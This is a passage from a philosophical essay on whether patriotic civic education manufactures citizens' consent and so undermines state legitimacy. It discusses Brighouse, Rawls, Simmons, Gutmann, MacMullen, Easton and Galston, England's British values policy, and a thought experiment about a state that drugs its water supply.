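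A justice theorist can reply that refusing a court, unlike refusing a plumber, leaves one's neighbours without protection against the person who refuses. That is a good reason for people in one place to have common rules, but it does not explain why they need these particular rulers. Suppose that a large, fair country annexes a small, fair one overnight without firing a shot, keeps its laws, and replaces its judges with equally honest ones. If justice were all that mattered, the small country's residents would have no grounds for complaint. Most people think they would, because nobody asked them. Now suppose that the large country also drugs the water, so that the residents wake up delighted with the change. Their delight does not seem to repair the wrong, and it may make it worse.

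The annexation shows that a state's right to rule these people depends on something besides the quality of its institutions. That might be the residents' claim, as a group, to govern themselves together, which a majority vote could satisfy even though some of them voted no. The example therefore doesn't support Simmons's much stronger requirement that each person give their own consent.

The table gives the conclusion each theorist would reach about the three countries.

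| View | Fair country, drugged water | Unjust country, drugged water | Fair country, open civics class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitkin: the government deserves consent | Citizens must obey | No duty to obey | Citizens must obey |
| Rawls: natural duty | Duty to support the institutions | No duty to support them | Duty to support the institutions |
| Buchanan: protection of rights | Doubtful, because of the means | Not legitimate | Legitimate, if democratic |
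| Simmons: personal consent | A good state with no right over those whose only consent came from the drug | Neither good nor entitled to rule | A good state with a right over those who freely consent |
| Brighouse: free majority consent | Just, but hardly legitimate | Neither just nor legitimate | Just, and legitimate if most citizens freely consent |

Nobody in the table accepts the unjust country as legitimate, so the justice reply cannot defend a regime that uses schooling to cover up abuses. It could defend the Pledge only in a country that is already fair, or nearly so. Thomas Hobbes is the major exception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he insisted that anything able to perform the function of an effective authority is justified and deserves obedience. On his view both drugged countries are legitimate if their governments are effective, and the drug helps make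 them effective. But few of those who put justice first would side with him, since his view leaves no room for saying that an effective ruler is unjust and so has no claim to obedience.

### What the drug destroys

The theorists in the table disagree about the just state that drugs its citizens partly because they want consent for different purposes. Consent may create a state's authority, it may be evidence that the state is just, or asking for it may be a way of respecting the people the state governs.

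Consent produced by the drug gives the state no authority, just as a signature under hypnosis creates no debt. An immigrant who swore allegiance before she ever drank the drugged water did consent, although she might say that the government's conduct since then releases her. Losing drug-produced consent as a source of authority is a serious problem for Simmons and Brighouse, but not for Pitkin and Rawls, who never thought that the state's authority came from agreement.

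As evidence, consent can only help to the extent that people are more likely to give it to a just state than to an unjust one. A little arithmetic makes this precise. Let an observer know nothing about a country except that one citizen, picked at random, approves of its constitution. Her odds that the country is just, as against unjust, are then

odds after hearing the answer = odds before × (chance of approval if just ÷ chance of approval if unjust)

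Suppose, with invented figures, that 80 per cent of citizens approve of a just state and 20 per cent approve of an unjust one. An observer who thinks the state is equally likely to be just or unjust asks one citizen, who approves. The probability that the state is just rises from 50 to 80 per cent. If everyone drinks the drug, everyone approves in both cases, and she learns nothing from the answer. If only half the population drinks it, approval is 90 per cent in a just state and 60 per cent in an unjust one, so a favourable answer raises the probability only to 60 per cent. An observer who knew about the drug could learn more by questioning people who draw their water from private wells and so have not drunk it.

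Civic education resembles the half-dosed country, except that nobody knows how strongly it affects approval, and few citizens escape it. This supports the modest version of Brighouse's argument, but the consent still has some value as evidence because some of the approval depends on how the state behaves. An observer can also look at the courts directly, and after watching a hundred fair trials may not need to ask citizens whether trials are fair.

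The justice reply is weakest against the view that consent matters as a form of respect. A government that asks its citizens whether they accept its rule treats them as people to whom it owes a justification, but if it also fixes their answer, it treats them as something to manage. This is true even in a just state, and even if every citizen, left alone, would have said yes, just as a stranger who takes a car without asking wrongs an owner who would have lent it.

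If this is right, Pitkin and Rawls may be correct that the drugged citizens of a fair country must still obey its laws, but drugging them may still be wrong. Whether the state has authority is a separate question from whether it may use a given method to shape its citizens' loyalty. A defender who shows that the American constitution deserves obedience has not shown that schools may use the Pledge to secure that obedience.

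### Whether justice should come first

Brighouse is sceptical of giving justice priority over legitimacy, because legitimacy would then be a far less interesting condition than liberals usually take it to be. That argument is weak by itself, since legitimacy might be less interesting than liberals had hoped. His description of liberalism as a doctrine that limits itself supports a better argument. A liberal theory of legitimacy restricts what a government may do even to bring about or preserve justice, and most arguments for civic education ignore this restriction and treat the usefulness of the lessons as sufficient justification. He leaves open which value should take priority in a real conflict, but objects that many advocates of civic education have assumed the answer.

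Brighouse raises an objection to his own view that is harder to answer. He criticises other theorists for neglecting the interests of children, and children have an interest in growing up under just institutions. If a country could not stay just without the lessons he condemns, rejecting them for the sake of consent would leave its children worse off. He replies that he is confident liberal justice can survive without those lessons, and that if it sometimes cannot, then in those circumstances nobody can maintain justice legitimately. He offers no evidence for his confidence, which rests on an empirical claim. But his opponents need evidence too, because the priority of justice excuses only the teaching needed to keep a country just. In the example, the open class is enough to keep the country fair, so the drug is unnecessary. A defender of the drug would have to describe a country where the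 class fails and the drug works.

Brighouse also accepts some loss of consent. Parents may object when the state teaches their children to compare ways of life. He reports Eamonn Callan's view that parents who do not want their children to become autonomous are to that extent unreasonable, so their consent adds no legitimacy and their objections take none away. Brighouse finds this attractive, but he also suggests that where legitimacy comes in degrees, the state may accept the loss of some reasonable adults' consent for the sake of the children. This concedes less to the justice reply than it seems to, because the interest he puts first is the children's interest in being able to consent freely later. The state gives up some consent now to make later consent worth having, and a government that drugs the water could not claim to be doing that.

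### Who certifies that the state is just

The example stipulates which country is fair, but the people who live there have to judge that for themselves. In both the fair country and the unjust one, citizens who have drunk the water believe that their constitution is good. The officials who run the waterworks presumably drink it too. If they justify the drug by saying that their institutions deserve support, they are relying on a judgment that the drug would have given them even if those institutions were unjust. So the justice reply might be true of a country even though its government isn't entitled to rely on it.

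The same difficulty affects schools, though less severely. The officials who defend patriotic lessons by saying that the republic is just took those lessons themselves. Pitkin argues that citizens who criticise their government use standards they learned from their own society. People learn the existing rules together with the criteria for assessing them, and can use the criteria against the rules. She suggests that this "may well be the most important single fact about social life". An American who learns at school that everyone is equal before the law can later notice that the police do not treat everyone equally.

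Her point answers the view that a state-formed judgment can never count against the state. It also gives a way to compare methods of teaching. Lessons that leave pupils with standards and some readiness to apply them to their own country preserve the means of correction. The drug leaves a citizen with the standards but removes her readiness to apply them to the constitution. She could still condemn a neighbouring country for jailing its critics, but she might not condemn her own for doing the same.

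Outsiders can help judge whether the state is just. Pitkin points out that bystanders and commentators judge governments too, although only the citizen has to decide whether to obey. A foreign court or a visiting reporter has not been drugged. But outsiders learned their standards in other societies, which may drug their citizens too, and governments have reasons to praise allies and condemn rivals. Agreement among outsiders is some evidence when they come from countries with different interests and schooling, but it cannot replace the judgment of the citizens, who know things about daily life that visitors miss.

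Rawls's principle of legitimacy makes the problem sharper, because it refers to what reasonable citizens could endorse, and the state's schools help make citizens reasonable. In *Civic Education: Political or Comprehensive?*, Elizabeth Edenberg distinguishes three parts of Rawls's idea of reasonableness. Reasonable people respect their fellow citizens as free and equal. They accept what Rawls calls the burdens of judgment, meaning that conscientious people can weigh the same evidence and reach different, equally reasonable conclusions. They also accept that political power is legitimate only if citizens settle basic questions by public reason, the kind of argument that people with different religions and philosophies could all accept.

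If schools teach respect, the burdens of judgment and the requirement of public reason, the state teaches children the test of its own legitimacy along with the belief that people who reject the test are unreasonable. The objections of a future critic who denies that legitimacy depends on public reason would then not count. Edenberg argues that civic education should teach respect and the burdens of judgment but leave out public reason, because a state that hopes to include many kinds of citizen should not demand so much. Her proposal also eases the certification problem, since pupils would learn to treat opponents as equals but would be free to decide for themselves what makes a government legitimate. Part of the problem would remain, because respect for others as free and equal is already a liberal standard. A theocrat would object that the state's schools had taught that standard to everyone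 who judges its legitimacy.

### The publicity condition

Rawls's further safeguard, the publicity condition, requires that all citizens could know how their society forms their attitudes and still support those methods. Edenberg describes the condition as itself educating citizens. Under a public conception of justice, people can know the principles their institutions embody and see how their rights and opportunities follow from an idea of citizens as free and equal, and the institutions can work without anyone keeping this reasoning secret.

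To apply the condition to the drug, suppose the fair country's government prints the facts about it on every water bill. A citizen learns that she would feel just as loyal if the courts were corrupt. She may still think the courts are honest, and may be right, but her loyalty no longer gives her any reason to think so. Similarly, someone who discovers that a hypnotist made him fond of his employer can't treat the fondness as a sign that the employer is kind, though the employer may be, and he will want to look again. The drug can produce loyalty in secret, but once the facts are public, citizens can't offer it to one another as a good way to become loyal.

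The drug might be strong enough to make people approve of being drugged. If the test were only whether their support survives learning about the drug, drug-induced support would pass. The test has to be whether support would survive among people who knew the facts and had been off the drug long enough to think about them. This fixes the test, but it relies on the idea of free judgment, which the test was supposed to help explain.

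*Moral Education and the Ethics of Consent* (2017), a chapter in a handbook on consent, reads both Rawls and Williams as proposing that moral and civic education does not spoil consent if the citizen would freely consent to having had it. The chapter argues that, as a result, either familiar practices of early education need radical and pervasive reform, or political philosophers must concede that state authority cannot be consensual "all the way down".

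A defender of civic education can accept the second option without much difficulty. Nobody chooses her first teachers, so a state's authority must be acceptable partly for some reason other than consent, and the obvious candidate is that the state is just. But this position is more modest than the one the justice reply began with, since citizens' agreement can still matter whenever they can give or withhold it, and the publicity condition still limits what the state may do to them before then.

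The condition is also weaker against the Pledge than against the drug, because the Pledge is not secret. Parents know that schools hold the recitation to make children love their country, and many support it for that reason. The drug would be more like the Pledge if the government introduced it openly. The citizens of the fair country might debate the proposal for a year, while the water is still clean, and then vote for it by a large majority. They would know what they were choosing, and each of them could say why. But their children would drink the water from birth, so by the time they were old enough to vote on whether to continue, they would be in favour.

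Publicity among adults therefore does not protect children unless the knowledge reaches them in a form they can use. A teacher can test this by explaining to her pupils what the lesson is for. In the open civics class, she can tell them that she wants them to be able to judge their institutions, and the explanation makes the lesson work better. Brighouse also expects that people who know the state has improved their ability to criticise it may become less suspicious of its motives, even if they never use that ability. A teacher leading the Pledge could tell six-year-olds that they recite it every morning because loyalty is easier to build before they can ask whether the country deserves it. Some schools might be willing to say so, but it would be strange to do it just before asking the children to recite the Pledge.

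## Lessons against bigotry, and the line between dispositions and verdicts

A teacher who hears one six-year-old mock another for the colour of his skin stops the mocking and lets the children see that she minds it, without opening a debate on whether racism is wrong. Amy Gutmann, who wants citizens to decide together what schools pass on to the next generation, thinks it is right to begin this way. In a passage that Brighouse quotes, she writes that children "first become the kind of people who are repelled by bigotry" and see the force of the reasons afterwards. On her account, the liberal reasons against bigotry have no force for someone who lacks that feeling, so a school could not get the same result by presenting bigotry as one view of the good life among many and then criticising it.

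A defender of civic education can build a reply to the manufactured-consent objection on this example:

1. Nobody can judge a state well without certain dispositions, such as minding when officials treat someone unfairly and being willing to hear an opponent out.
2. Children acquire these dispositions through example and practice, before they can weigh the reasons for them.
3. Schools may therefore form them, because they make free judgment possible.
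4. If schools leave verdicts to the citizens, the consent that citizens later give is still their own.

This disposition reply challenges the central step of the charge, that patriotic civic education works regardless of the institutions' merit. Suppose a girl has learned at school to mind when people in authority treat someone unfairly. While the courts in her country are honest, she has no complaint against them, but if they become corrupt, she will be among the first to object. The school caused the disposition, and the disposition makes her support depend more closely on how the courts behave. Loyalty is also a disposition, but it makes support depend less on the courts' behavior, since a loyal citizen will go on supporting them for some time after they become corrupt. So it matters not only that a school teaches dispositions but also how those dispositions affect later judgment.

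McDonough (2016), in *Review of Civics Beyond Critics*, accepts that the survival of liberal democracy depends to some extent on a critical mass of citizens with certain dispositions. He adds that theorists disagree about which ones. Tolerance, patriotic loyalty and mutual respect all have defenders.

Gutmann's example supports her claim that the feeling usually comes before the reasons, which is hard to dispute. Her further claim, that the reasons have no power without the feeling, is harder to accept, since some adults do give up prejudices they grew up with, though perhaps they were persuaded only because of some sympathy they already had. A bigoted father can teach in the same order. He teaches his son to feel disgust at the neighbours and supplies the reasons when the boy is older, and the boy finds them convincing because of the disgust. The order in which a child learns therefore cannot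 show whether she has acquired a capacity for judgment or a prejudice.

### Reaching reason through habit

In *Reason and Habit*, the British philosopher of education R. S. Peters (1974) called the general difficulty the paradox of moral education. Adults first train a child to act from good habits, but she must somehow become a person who acts on reasons. Harðarson (2021), in *The Paradox of Moral Education and Locke's Second Perfection*, quotes Peters's image of children who must "enter the palace of Reason through the courtyard of Habit and Tradition". Harðarson considers this a dilemma for anyone who follows Aristotle, though not a logical paradox.

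Aristotle held that we become just by doing just actions, as people become builders by building and harpists by playing the harp. He compared a pupil's soul to ground that a farmer prepares before sowing, because the pupil has to learn through habit to enjoy and hate the right things before argument can help her much. But as Harðarson notes, Aristotle did not explain in detail how habituation leads to autonomy.

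Vigani's *Habituation into Virtue and the Alleged Paradox of Moral Education* argues that some philosophers misread Aristotle when they describe habituation as mechanical training that adults impose from outside, without instruction. This misreading leaves them wondering how habituation could produce a person who thinks critically and acts well for her own reasons. Aristotle did assign the virtues of character to the non-rational part of the soul, but he thought this part can listen to reason and obey it. He also thought habituation should continue into adulthood, so it must overlap with teaching. And he held that people learning virtue need teachers. If habituation were only drill, enforcers would be enough.

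Her main example is the habit of saying "please" and "thank you", which many parents instil well before their children start school. Vigani argues that even this habit, the good habit most likely to be mindless, is usually instilled in a way that encourages reflection. A parent who asks "What do you say?" is getting the child to notice that somebody has done something for her.

This shows only that habit need not stifle reason. Vigani draws on the psychologist Wendy Wood, who defines a habit as a mental link between a cue and a response, formed by repeating an action for a reward. Habits resist change, and an established one can continue after the reward stops. Vigani thinks this helps explain how habit makes a virtue stable. In civic education, this persistence is a reason for caution, because a habit of standing for the flag could outlast whatever the country had done to deserve it.

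According to Curren (2023), Peters himself thought the puzzle was ultimately an empirical one about how children develop. If he was right, a defender of the disposition reply needs some evidence that pupils who acquire a disposition early can revise it later. This is easy to overlook in Gutmann's example, because few readers want anyone to revise their aversion to bigotry.

### Turning criticism on the values themselves

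Brighouse accepts that children must learn some values before they can reflect critically on any, but he finds this awkward. Schools that encourage rational inquiry do so because they think it is a better guide to the truth than trusting the authorities. A bright pupil might then ask why the authorities did not leave liberal values to compete on their merits. Brighouse answers that giving these values a head start is acceptable if they face criticism once pupils are able to criticise them.

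This is the thought behind his critical-scrutiny condition, which permits civic education only if it directs pupils' criticism at the values it teaches. A citizen whose values have survived criticism holds them as her own, like the socialist with the storytelling grandmother, and an observer has some reason to think they are not simply the state's work.

Gutmann also wants critical citizens, and her schools would teach pupils to assess political arguments. She wants them to question the routine demands of democratic life when those demands seem to threaten its foundations, such as respect for persons. They might object, for example, that police who stop people because of their race violate that respect. Brighouse would also have pupils ask whether equal respect is the right foundation, and what someone who rejects liberalism would put in its place. He thinks that without these questions,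 criticism helps the state survive but does little for its legitimacy.

Nobody can examine all her values at once, but this matters little if she can examine the others later. A more serious problem is that a disposition may keep her from testing it fairly. Someone who has learned to find bigotry repulsive will probably find the arguments for it repulsive too, so she will keep her aversion after the lesson whether or not the arguments against bigotry are good.

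Brighouse thinks a child can autonomously accept or reject a religious view only if she has heard somewhat enthusiastic advocacy of it, and he would let believers speak in the classroom. Most schools would rightly refuse to invite a racist to address a class that includes the children he despises. Anti-bigotry will therefore face gentler scrutiny than most values. But an aversion to bigotry does little to protect a state from criticism, so weak scrutiny of it harms legitimacy less than weak scrutiny of loyalty would.

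Brighouse also distinguishes teaching pupils the skills of autonomy from making them autonomous. The skills include telling anecdote from statistics and noticing when one has talked oneself into preferring the only option available. As his comparison with Latin implies, he argues only for teaching the skills. His reason is that children have an interest in finding a way of life that is good and that they can endorse from the inside, not that the state needs thoughtful citizens. The way of life their parents hand down may not be good, or the children may be unable to endorse it.

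Brighouse admits that the distinction is hard to maintain in a classroom. A coach can hardly teach a sport without conveying that it is worth playing, and a child will not assess what authorities tell her unless she is confident that she can. Teachers therefore have to instil an attitude along with the skills. Shelley Burtt, who defends deference to religious parents, argues that a strong religious faith may be a real option only for children who do not meet secular alternatives too early. Brighouse replies that many adults from secular homes become religious, though he does not claim that this decisively refutes her.

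The distinction is also hard to reconcile with his criticism of Gutmann. Brighouse faults her for equipping citizens to examine their values without encouraging them to do it, but he says that his own programme improves their opportunities for reasoned consent "without encouraging it". In a footnote he explains that his concern for legitimacy leads him to favour actively encouraging reflection on the values behind institutions, but also makes him uneasy about actively encouraging autonomy. Perhaps he means that a teacher should make the class examine equal respect as an exercise and leave them free as adults to examine nothing further. On this reading, his condition applies to lessons and not to the pupils' characters, and the state does not try to form even a disposition to reflect. The drawback is that a citizen may have examined her values only once, at fifteen, in work that a teacher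 marked.

### Tolerance, love of country and jury trials

A line between dispositions and verdicts helps schools only if teachers can tell which side a lesson falls on. Tolerance is harder to place than it looks. In *Teaching liberal values*, the philosopher Christina Easton (2022) points out that political theorists usually take tolerance to mean only not interfering with others, while teaching materials often take it to mean having no negative beliefs about them.

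Non-interference is close to a pure disposition. A pupil can think her neighbour's religion false, even wicked, and still leave him alone, as long as she accepts that he has the same rights as she does. Appreciation requires more. Someone who believes that any attentive person will recognise the Qur'an as God's final revelation has a reason to disapprove of people who ignore its commands. Easton argues that to stop disapproving, she would have to believe something like the claim that ultimate questions are hard to answer, which many believers reject. A school that teaches her to appreciate every religion therefore teaches her a verdict about religion, even if no teacher states it.

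Theorists dispute whether a democracy needs the more demanding kind of tolerance. Murphy (2013) reports in *Against Civic Schooling* that some liberals think political toleration rests on moral virtues such as autonomy and respect for moral diversity. Others think a person can be a very good citizen of a liberal democracy without being morally liberal. If the latter are right, schools have no civic reason to teach more than non-interference.

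Even teaching non-interference requires some verdicts, because no plausible view of tolerance covers everything. Easton has found, as a teacher and in her research, that pupils tend to think being tolerant means accepting all views as equal. A teacher has to explain why pupils should put up with an offensive sermon but not with a beating, which she can do only by weighing peace and other people's autonomy against the badness of what is tolerated. These verdicts concern how neighbours may treat one another. Teaching them may wrong a family that disagrees, but it does little to secure anyone's approval of the state, so the manufactured-consent objection has less force here than against teaching loyalty.

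Love of country is different, because what pupils learn to love is close to the thing whose legitimacy is in dispute. The political theorist Ian MacMullen, whose 2015 book defends more character education than most liberals would allow, still rejects patriotic love. According to Boot's (2016) review, *Civics Beyond Critics*, MacMullen argues that such love blinds people to their polity's faults and that schools that cultivate it rely on too rosy a picture of the country's history.

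MacMullen proposes civic identification instead, a sense that the polity is one's own and that one is responsible for how it fares. As *Civics Beyond Social Science* (Hippe, 2016) describes the method, teachers would say "we" and "our country" as often as possible. They would let pupils see their pride when the country acts justly and their shame when it does not, without letting pride dominate.

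Pride and shame of this kind follow the country's conduct, so civic identification responds more to the country's merits than loyalty does, but it still contains a verdict. Suppose the large country that annexed a small one overnight taught the small country's children to be ashamed of its wrongs. The children would learn to condemn those wrongs, but also to take for granted that the large country was theirs. A separatist could agree with every criticism and still object to the word "our". Hippe asks how young French Muslims who face discrimination would respond to such talk, and suspects that it may sound empty in unequal societies.

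Boot thinks MacMullen gave up on patriotic love too soon. He cites Henry David Thoreau, who argued that true patriots for the most part resist the state, and Martin Luther King, who spoke of breaking the law lovingly. Schools could teach that patriots inform themselves and speak up. Boot also doubts that people can identify with a country without feeling any affection for it. His examples show that people can love their country without losing their judgment, but they are weaker evidence of what schools usually produce, because people who loved their country and kept quiet about its faults did not become famous for doing so.

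In MacMullen's lesson on courts, the school teaches a verdict outright. In Boot's example, American children would learn to believe that jury trials are fairer than inquisitorial ones, in which a judge leads the inquiry into the facts. A teacher who kept to dispositions would try to make pupils care whether an accused person gets a fair hearing, then have them compare how the two procedures treat the poor, the unpopular and the innocent. Some pupils might come to prefer juries for reasons they could state, but the taught verdict does not depend on such reasons. A country with inquisitorial trials that adopted the same policy would teach its children the opposite, so children's beliefs about fair trials would depend on where they went to school, and the two lessons could not both be true.

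MacMullen's advice on elections raises the same difficulty. Hippe reports that MacMullen would have German schools encourage support for proportional representation and American schools favour the majoritarian system, while British schools would debate the matter openly because it is very controversial there. MacMullen could say that each system suits its own country, so both lessons might be true. But then schools need only teach that the system works well in their country, and pupils could check that against the country's record.

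Turning the verdict into a disposition does not help either. Hippe also reads MacMullen as arguing for "Burkean trust", named after Edmund Burke, a mild presumption in favour of laws that have lasted. A teacher might cultivate it by praising the founders' wisdom. Such trust is a disposition, but a pupil who has it and knows only that an institution has lasted will conclude that the institution is good. MacMullen wants only a low degree of this trust. Boot reads him as rejecting any general bias in favour of existing institutions, because it would leave almost no room for dissent even where dissent was needed. On Boot's reading, MacMullen prefers to choose particular institutions to favour.

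### MacMullen's trade

MacMullen is willing to let schools teach some verdicts, so he does not need a line between dispositions and verdicts. The view he calls orthodox would limit character education to a few basic and universal values, on the grounds that anything more would weaken pupils' ability to think for themselves. He agrees that autonomy is extremely important but denies that it should always take priority over other goods. In a passage Boot quotes, he writes that when the teaching that would best reproduce and improve a liberal democracy is not the best for autonomy, "it is often perfectly appropriate to sacrifice autonomy to some degree". He argues in the same way for teaching habits of obedience to law.

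He expects several benefits in exchange for some autonomy. Political stability encourages investment and strengthens the habit of obeying the law. People are more content when they approve of the institutions they have to live under, and more likely to comply with the laws and identify with the polity. He adds that an unbiased education does not guarantee sound opinions either. A bias for existing institutions may block some progress, but it is also a "bulwark against regression". He thinks teaching pupils about the value of stability would not be enough, because the downsides of political change seem abstract and remote to the young.

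MacMullen concedes that a favoured institution may turn out to be a bad one, and that a polity should not manufacture the consent on which it depends. He thinks that these objections limit the bias without ruling it out. Hippe lists five signs that schools may favour a law or institution:

- It has lasted for at least a generation.
- An overwhelming majority of adult citizens support it.
- Those adults did not have a biased education themselves.
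- People are free to oppose it.
- Most of the people it disadvantages believe that it is justified.

The five signs need not all be present, and MacMullen thinks no formula could settle how many are enough. He also holds that teachers may not indoctrinate, leave out counterarguments or present them too unfavourably, and that older pupils should know the strongest case against their country's institutions. The bias is supposed to lie in how teachers present the alternatives. Hippe reasonably asks how the presentation could be biased if teachers may not skew the arguments.

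The condition that supporters did not have a biased education does the most to answer the manufactured-consent objection, because the bias then rests on consent that the schools did not produce. But a country could not meet this condition for long. Suppose American adults who studied juries in open lessons overwhelmingly approve of them. Schools may then teach these adults' children that juries are fairer. When the children grow up, their approval will not count, because their lessons were biased, and the schools would have to return to open lessons for a generation before they could teach the bias again. MacMullen can escape the cycle by waiving the condition, but then schools could use the approval they had taught to justify more of the same teaching.

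The approval of disadvantaged people is also less reassuring than it looks. Tom Tyler, a professor of law and psychology whom Hippe quotes, reports studies in which both the people who lose from a social arrangement and those who gain from it want to believe it is just, because the belief reduces their anxiety and frustration. Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann, who studied public opinion, described how people keep unpopular opinions to themselves for fear of isolation. So a majority may look larger than it is, and the people with the most reason to object may not complain. Bernard Williams worried about this kind of acceptance.

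An institution's longevity is also a mixed sign of its worth. Hippe cites the political scientist Francis Fukuyama against MacMullen. Fukuyama argues that stable institutions decay when circumstances change and insiders block reform. If young people struggle to imagine the costs of change, they may struggle even more to imagine the benefits of an untried alternative. Hippe thinks that parents, who influence pupils' political beliefs far more than civics lessons do, mostly favour the status quo, and that school could be the only place where pupils meet serious criticism of it. MacMullen doubts that the bias towards the status quo outside school is so strong.

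Neither side has much direct evidence. Hippe cites a cross-country study by Christian Welzel and Russell Dalton, in which assertive citizens had good effects on government and deferential ones had none, though good government may also make citizens more assertive. Boot finds MacMullen's overall case convincing but wants to know whether biased lessons reduce critical thinking at all, since if they don't, there is no loss to justify. It is also unclear whether the bias protects anything, and a ministry might use the five signs only to judge when a bias is excusable.

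MacMullen counts parents, the media and popular culture among the educators, so he does not claim that the state should do all the shaping. But the state does produce consent when a child learns to prefer juries in a public school rather than at home. His trade-off therefore accepts some of the harm that the objection describes.

### England's "fundamental British values"

In 2014 the English government began requiring all schools to promote "fundamental British values", which it listed as democracy, the rule of law, individual liberty, and respect and tolerance between people of different faiths and beliefs. Easton recounts that many schools took the policy to be about national pride and held a "pie week", had pupils dress up as the royal family, or served fish and chips in the playground under Union bunting. She argues that the policy's primary purpose was to respond to the threat of terrorism.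 The list first appeared in that form in a 2011 document from Prevent, the government's programme against terrorism and radicalisation, as part of a definition of extremism as "vocal or active opposition to fundamental British values".

The list mixes dispositions with verdicts. Respect and tolerance are dispositions. Democracy and the rule of law are ways of organising a state, and a pupil who accepts them as values has reached a verdict on the kind of state England claims to be. She could reach that verdict freely, but Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, assesses pupils' "acceptance of and engagement with" the values and has downgraded several schools for failing to promote them. Parents may avoid a downgraded school, so schools have a reason to aim for acceptance, whether or not pupils have judged for themselves.

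Inspectors will find it hard to tell whether pupils agree with what they are taught, are playing along or have never thought about it, because classroom displays and polite answers look much alike in each case. Aristotle distinguished the virtuous person, who acts well willingly, from one who acts well against contrary desires, and Vigani points out that their outward behaviour can be the same. Research by Carol Vincent, which Easton cites, found that schools most often satisfied the policy by repackaging what they already did, so its effect on pupils' opinions may have been small.

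The link with Prevent has made scrutiny harder. Teachers have to look out for extremist views and refer pupils at risk to a colleague responsible for Prevent. Since the definition of extremism includes opposition to the values, a teacher could report a pupil for arguing in class that democracy is a poor form of government. The critical-scrutiny condition requires teachers to invite that argument, but Easton warns that pupils may be afraid to make it. In a survey she cites, half of 225 school and college staff, and 76 per cent of black and minority ethnic respondents, thought the Prevent duty had made Muslim students more likely to feel stigmatised. These are the impressions of staff, but they concern the pupils the government mainly aimed the policy at.

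Easton would keep the teaching of liberal values but separate it from counter-extremism. She proposes a compulsory subject with trained teachers and enough time for discussion, which Vincent found scarce. Teachers would steer the discussion towards the values, while admitting they might be wrong and encouraging pupils to question them. She compares this with some Church of England schools, which hope pupils will come to hold Anglican beliefs but make them aware of other options. Many pupils at these schools never become Anglicans.

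Easton thinks schools may teach verdicts as well as dispositions. On the view she calls thin comprehensive liberalism, a state should look for policies with the least controversial justifications, but it may rely on disputed values to protect children's well-being or citizens' liberty, equality and rights. Schools could therefore aim to convince pupils that women's nature does not confine them to the home, or that gay relationships can be loving and healthy. She defends teaching these verdicts because they benefit children and because pupils remain free to argue.

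Steered discussion can satisfy Brighouse's condition, since it directs criticism at the values that the school teaches. It can also fail to, because a teacher who knows where the discussion should end can choose weak opponents and sum up at a convenient moment. Easton expects some pupils to reject the values, so if none ever do, the discussion was probably not genuine. This check is rough, since pupils can drop a value as unthinkingly as they adopted it. A government might also put up with pupils who decide that tolerance is overrated but be much less willing to accept pupils who decide that parliament has no right to make law. But pupils' consent to parliament would mean little if the lessons had not left them free to reach that conclusion.

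## Heroic history taught for the sake of stability

A government that leaves pupils free to reject parliament takes a risk, and William Galston designed a civic education that would reduce it. In *Liberal Purposes* (1991) he wrote that rational inquiry and civic education still clash in liberal societies. He says, in a passage Brighouse quotes at length, that few people accept the core commitments of a liberal society by reasoning, so teachers who want children to accept them need a method "far more rhetorical than rational". He expects rigorous research to support complicated, "revisionist" accounts of the leading figures in American history, but he thinks civic education needs a nobler story, with "a pantheon of heroes who confer legitimacy on central institutions" and whom pupils can imitate. He doubts that more than a few adults will ever move beyond the commitment that such teaching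 produces.

Thomas Jefferson, who wrote that all men are created equal, also held hundreds of people in slavery. A rigorous lesson would cover both facts and ask how he lived with them. A lesson that followed Galston's plan would presumably dwell on the sentence and pass quickly over the slavery. Levine and MacMullen want patriotic or civic lessons to be accurate, whereas Galston admits that good history would interfere with his lessons. Traub still cites Galston's idea in *The Liberal Case For Virtue* as an example of a liberalism that promotes a view of the good life, though he remarks that the plan goes "way beyond" critical inquiry.

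The stability reply defends this teaching as follows:

1. People can judge freely only in a secure political order.
2. A liberal order is secure only if most of its citizens are loyal to it and obey its laws.
3. Few people become loyal or law-abiding by reasoning.
4. Schools should therefore win children's loyalty by rhetoric, including heroic history.

Unlike defenders who give the justice reply, Galston can't say that consent hardly matters, because he defends heroic history as a protection for freedom of conscience, which his critics also value. In effect, he asks citizens to accept some unfree teaching so that they can judge freely about everything else.

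### What those who benefit owe

Even if loyal citizens are useful to the state, Galston still has to explain why any particular person must become one. Adapting an argument of Locke's, he argues that the state may require people who accept its benefits to contribute to the stability those benefits depend on, because fairness requires them to share the burdens of cooperation. Someone who enjoys peace, courts and freedom of worship but leaves others to maintain them is free riding. On this view, citizens owe loyalty as a contribution to that stability, much as they owe taxes.

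The argument fits adults better than children. Simmons distinguished accepting a benefit from merely receiving it, and a seven-year-old has only received the protection of the courts. Galston could answer that she will accept it later and that schools have to prepare her. Brighouse objects that the argument leaves out what the state owes to children. It treats them only as future contributors.

It is also unclear why anyone would owe loyalty as such. Suppose a woman pays her taxes, serves on juries and obeys the law, but privately thinks the constitution was a mistake. Her neighbours have no obvious complaint against her, since she has done what the upkeep requires. Galston could say that most people won't go on doing these things without loyal feelings. That may be true, but then the feelings are a means of getting people to do what they owe, not part of what they owe. Some ways of getting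 people to do what they owe are also wrong. A tax office, for example, may not show people false accounts so that they pay cheerfully.

### Whether order depends on loyalty

The most plausible part of Galston's argument is that free judgment needs a secure order, since a family hiding from a militia has little opportunity to compare constitutions. Williams called how to secure order, protection and trust the first question of politics because a society has to answer it before it can answer, or even ask, any other. He added that no society answers it for good.

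Williams would still be an awkward ally for Galston because of Williams's critical theory principle, which discounts people's acceptance of a justification if that acceptance is produced by the coercive power being justified. The law compels children to attend the lessons in which Galston's heroes confer legitimacy on the institutions that make the law. On most readings of "produced by", the principle would discount the acceptance those lessons create.

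Order can also mean two things. For Williams it means roughly that people are safe and can trust one another enough to cooperate. It can also mean the survival of particular institutions, such as those that Galston's heroes legitimate, and a country can replace some of them peacefully. In 1993 New Zealanders voted in a referendum to give up the electoral system they had used for generations, and the change was peaceful. They were loyal to something, perhaps to the practice of settling such matters by vote, but they didn't need to revere the old system to stay at peace. A defence of order in the first sense therefore does not automatically justify reverence for a senate or a supreme court.

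Jensen's *The Problem of Liberal Democratic Political Culture* asks whether contemporary philosophers are right to reject Kant's claim that even a nation of devils could organise a state if they were intelligent, since good laws could set their selfish aims against one another. It contrasts this with Galston's view that a liberal society depends on virtuous citizens. Some of Kant's devils would have to be judges and police officers, however, and they would take bribes. This supports Galston, who ties many of the virtues he describes to particular offices, such as fair judgment for judges and attentiveness for elected representatives. But a judge can be fair without being especially patriotic.

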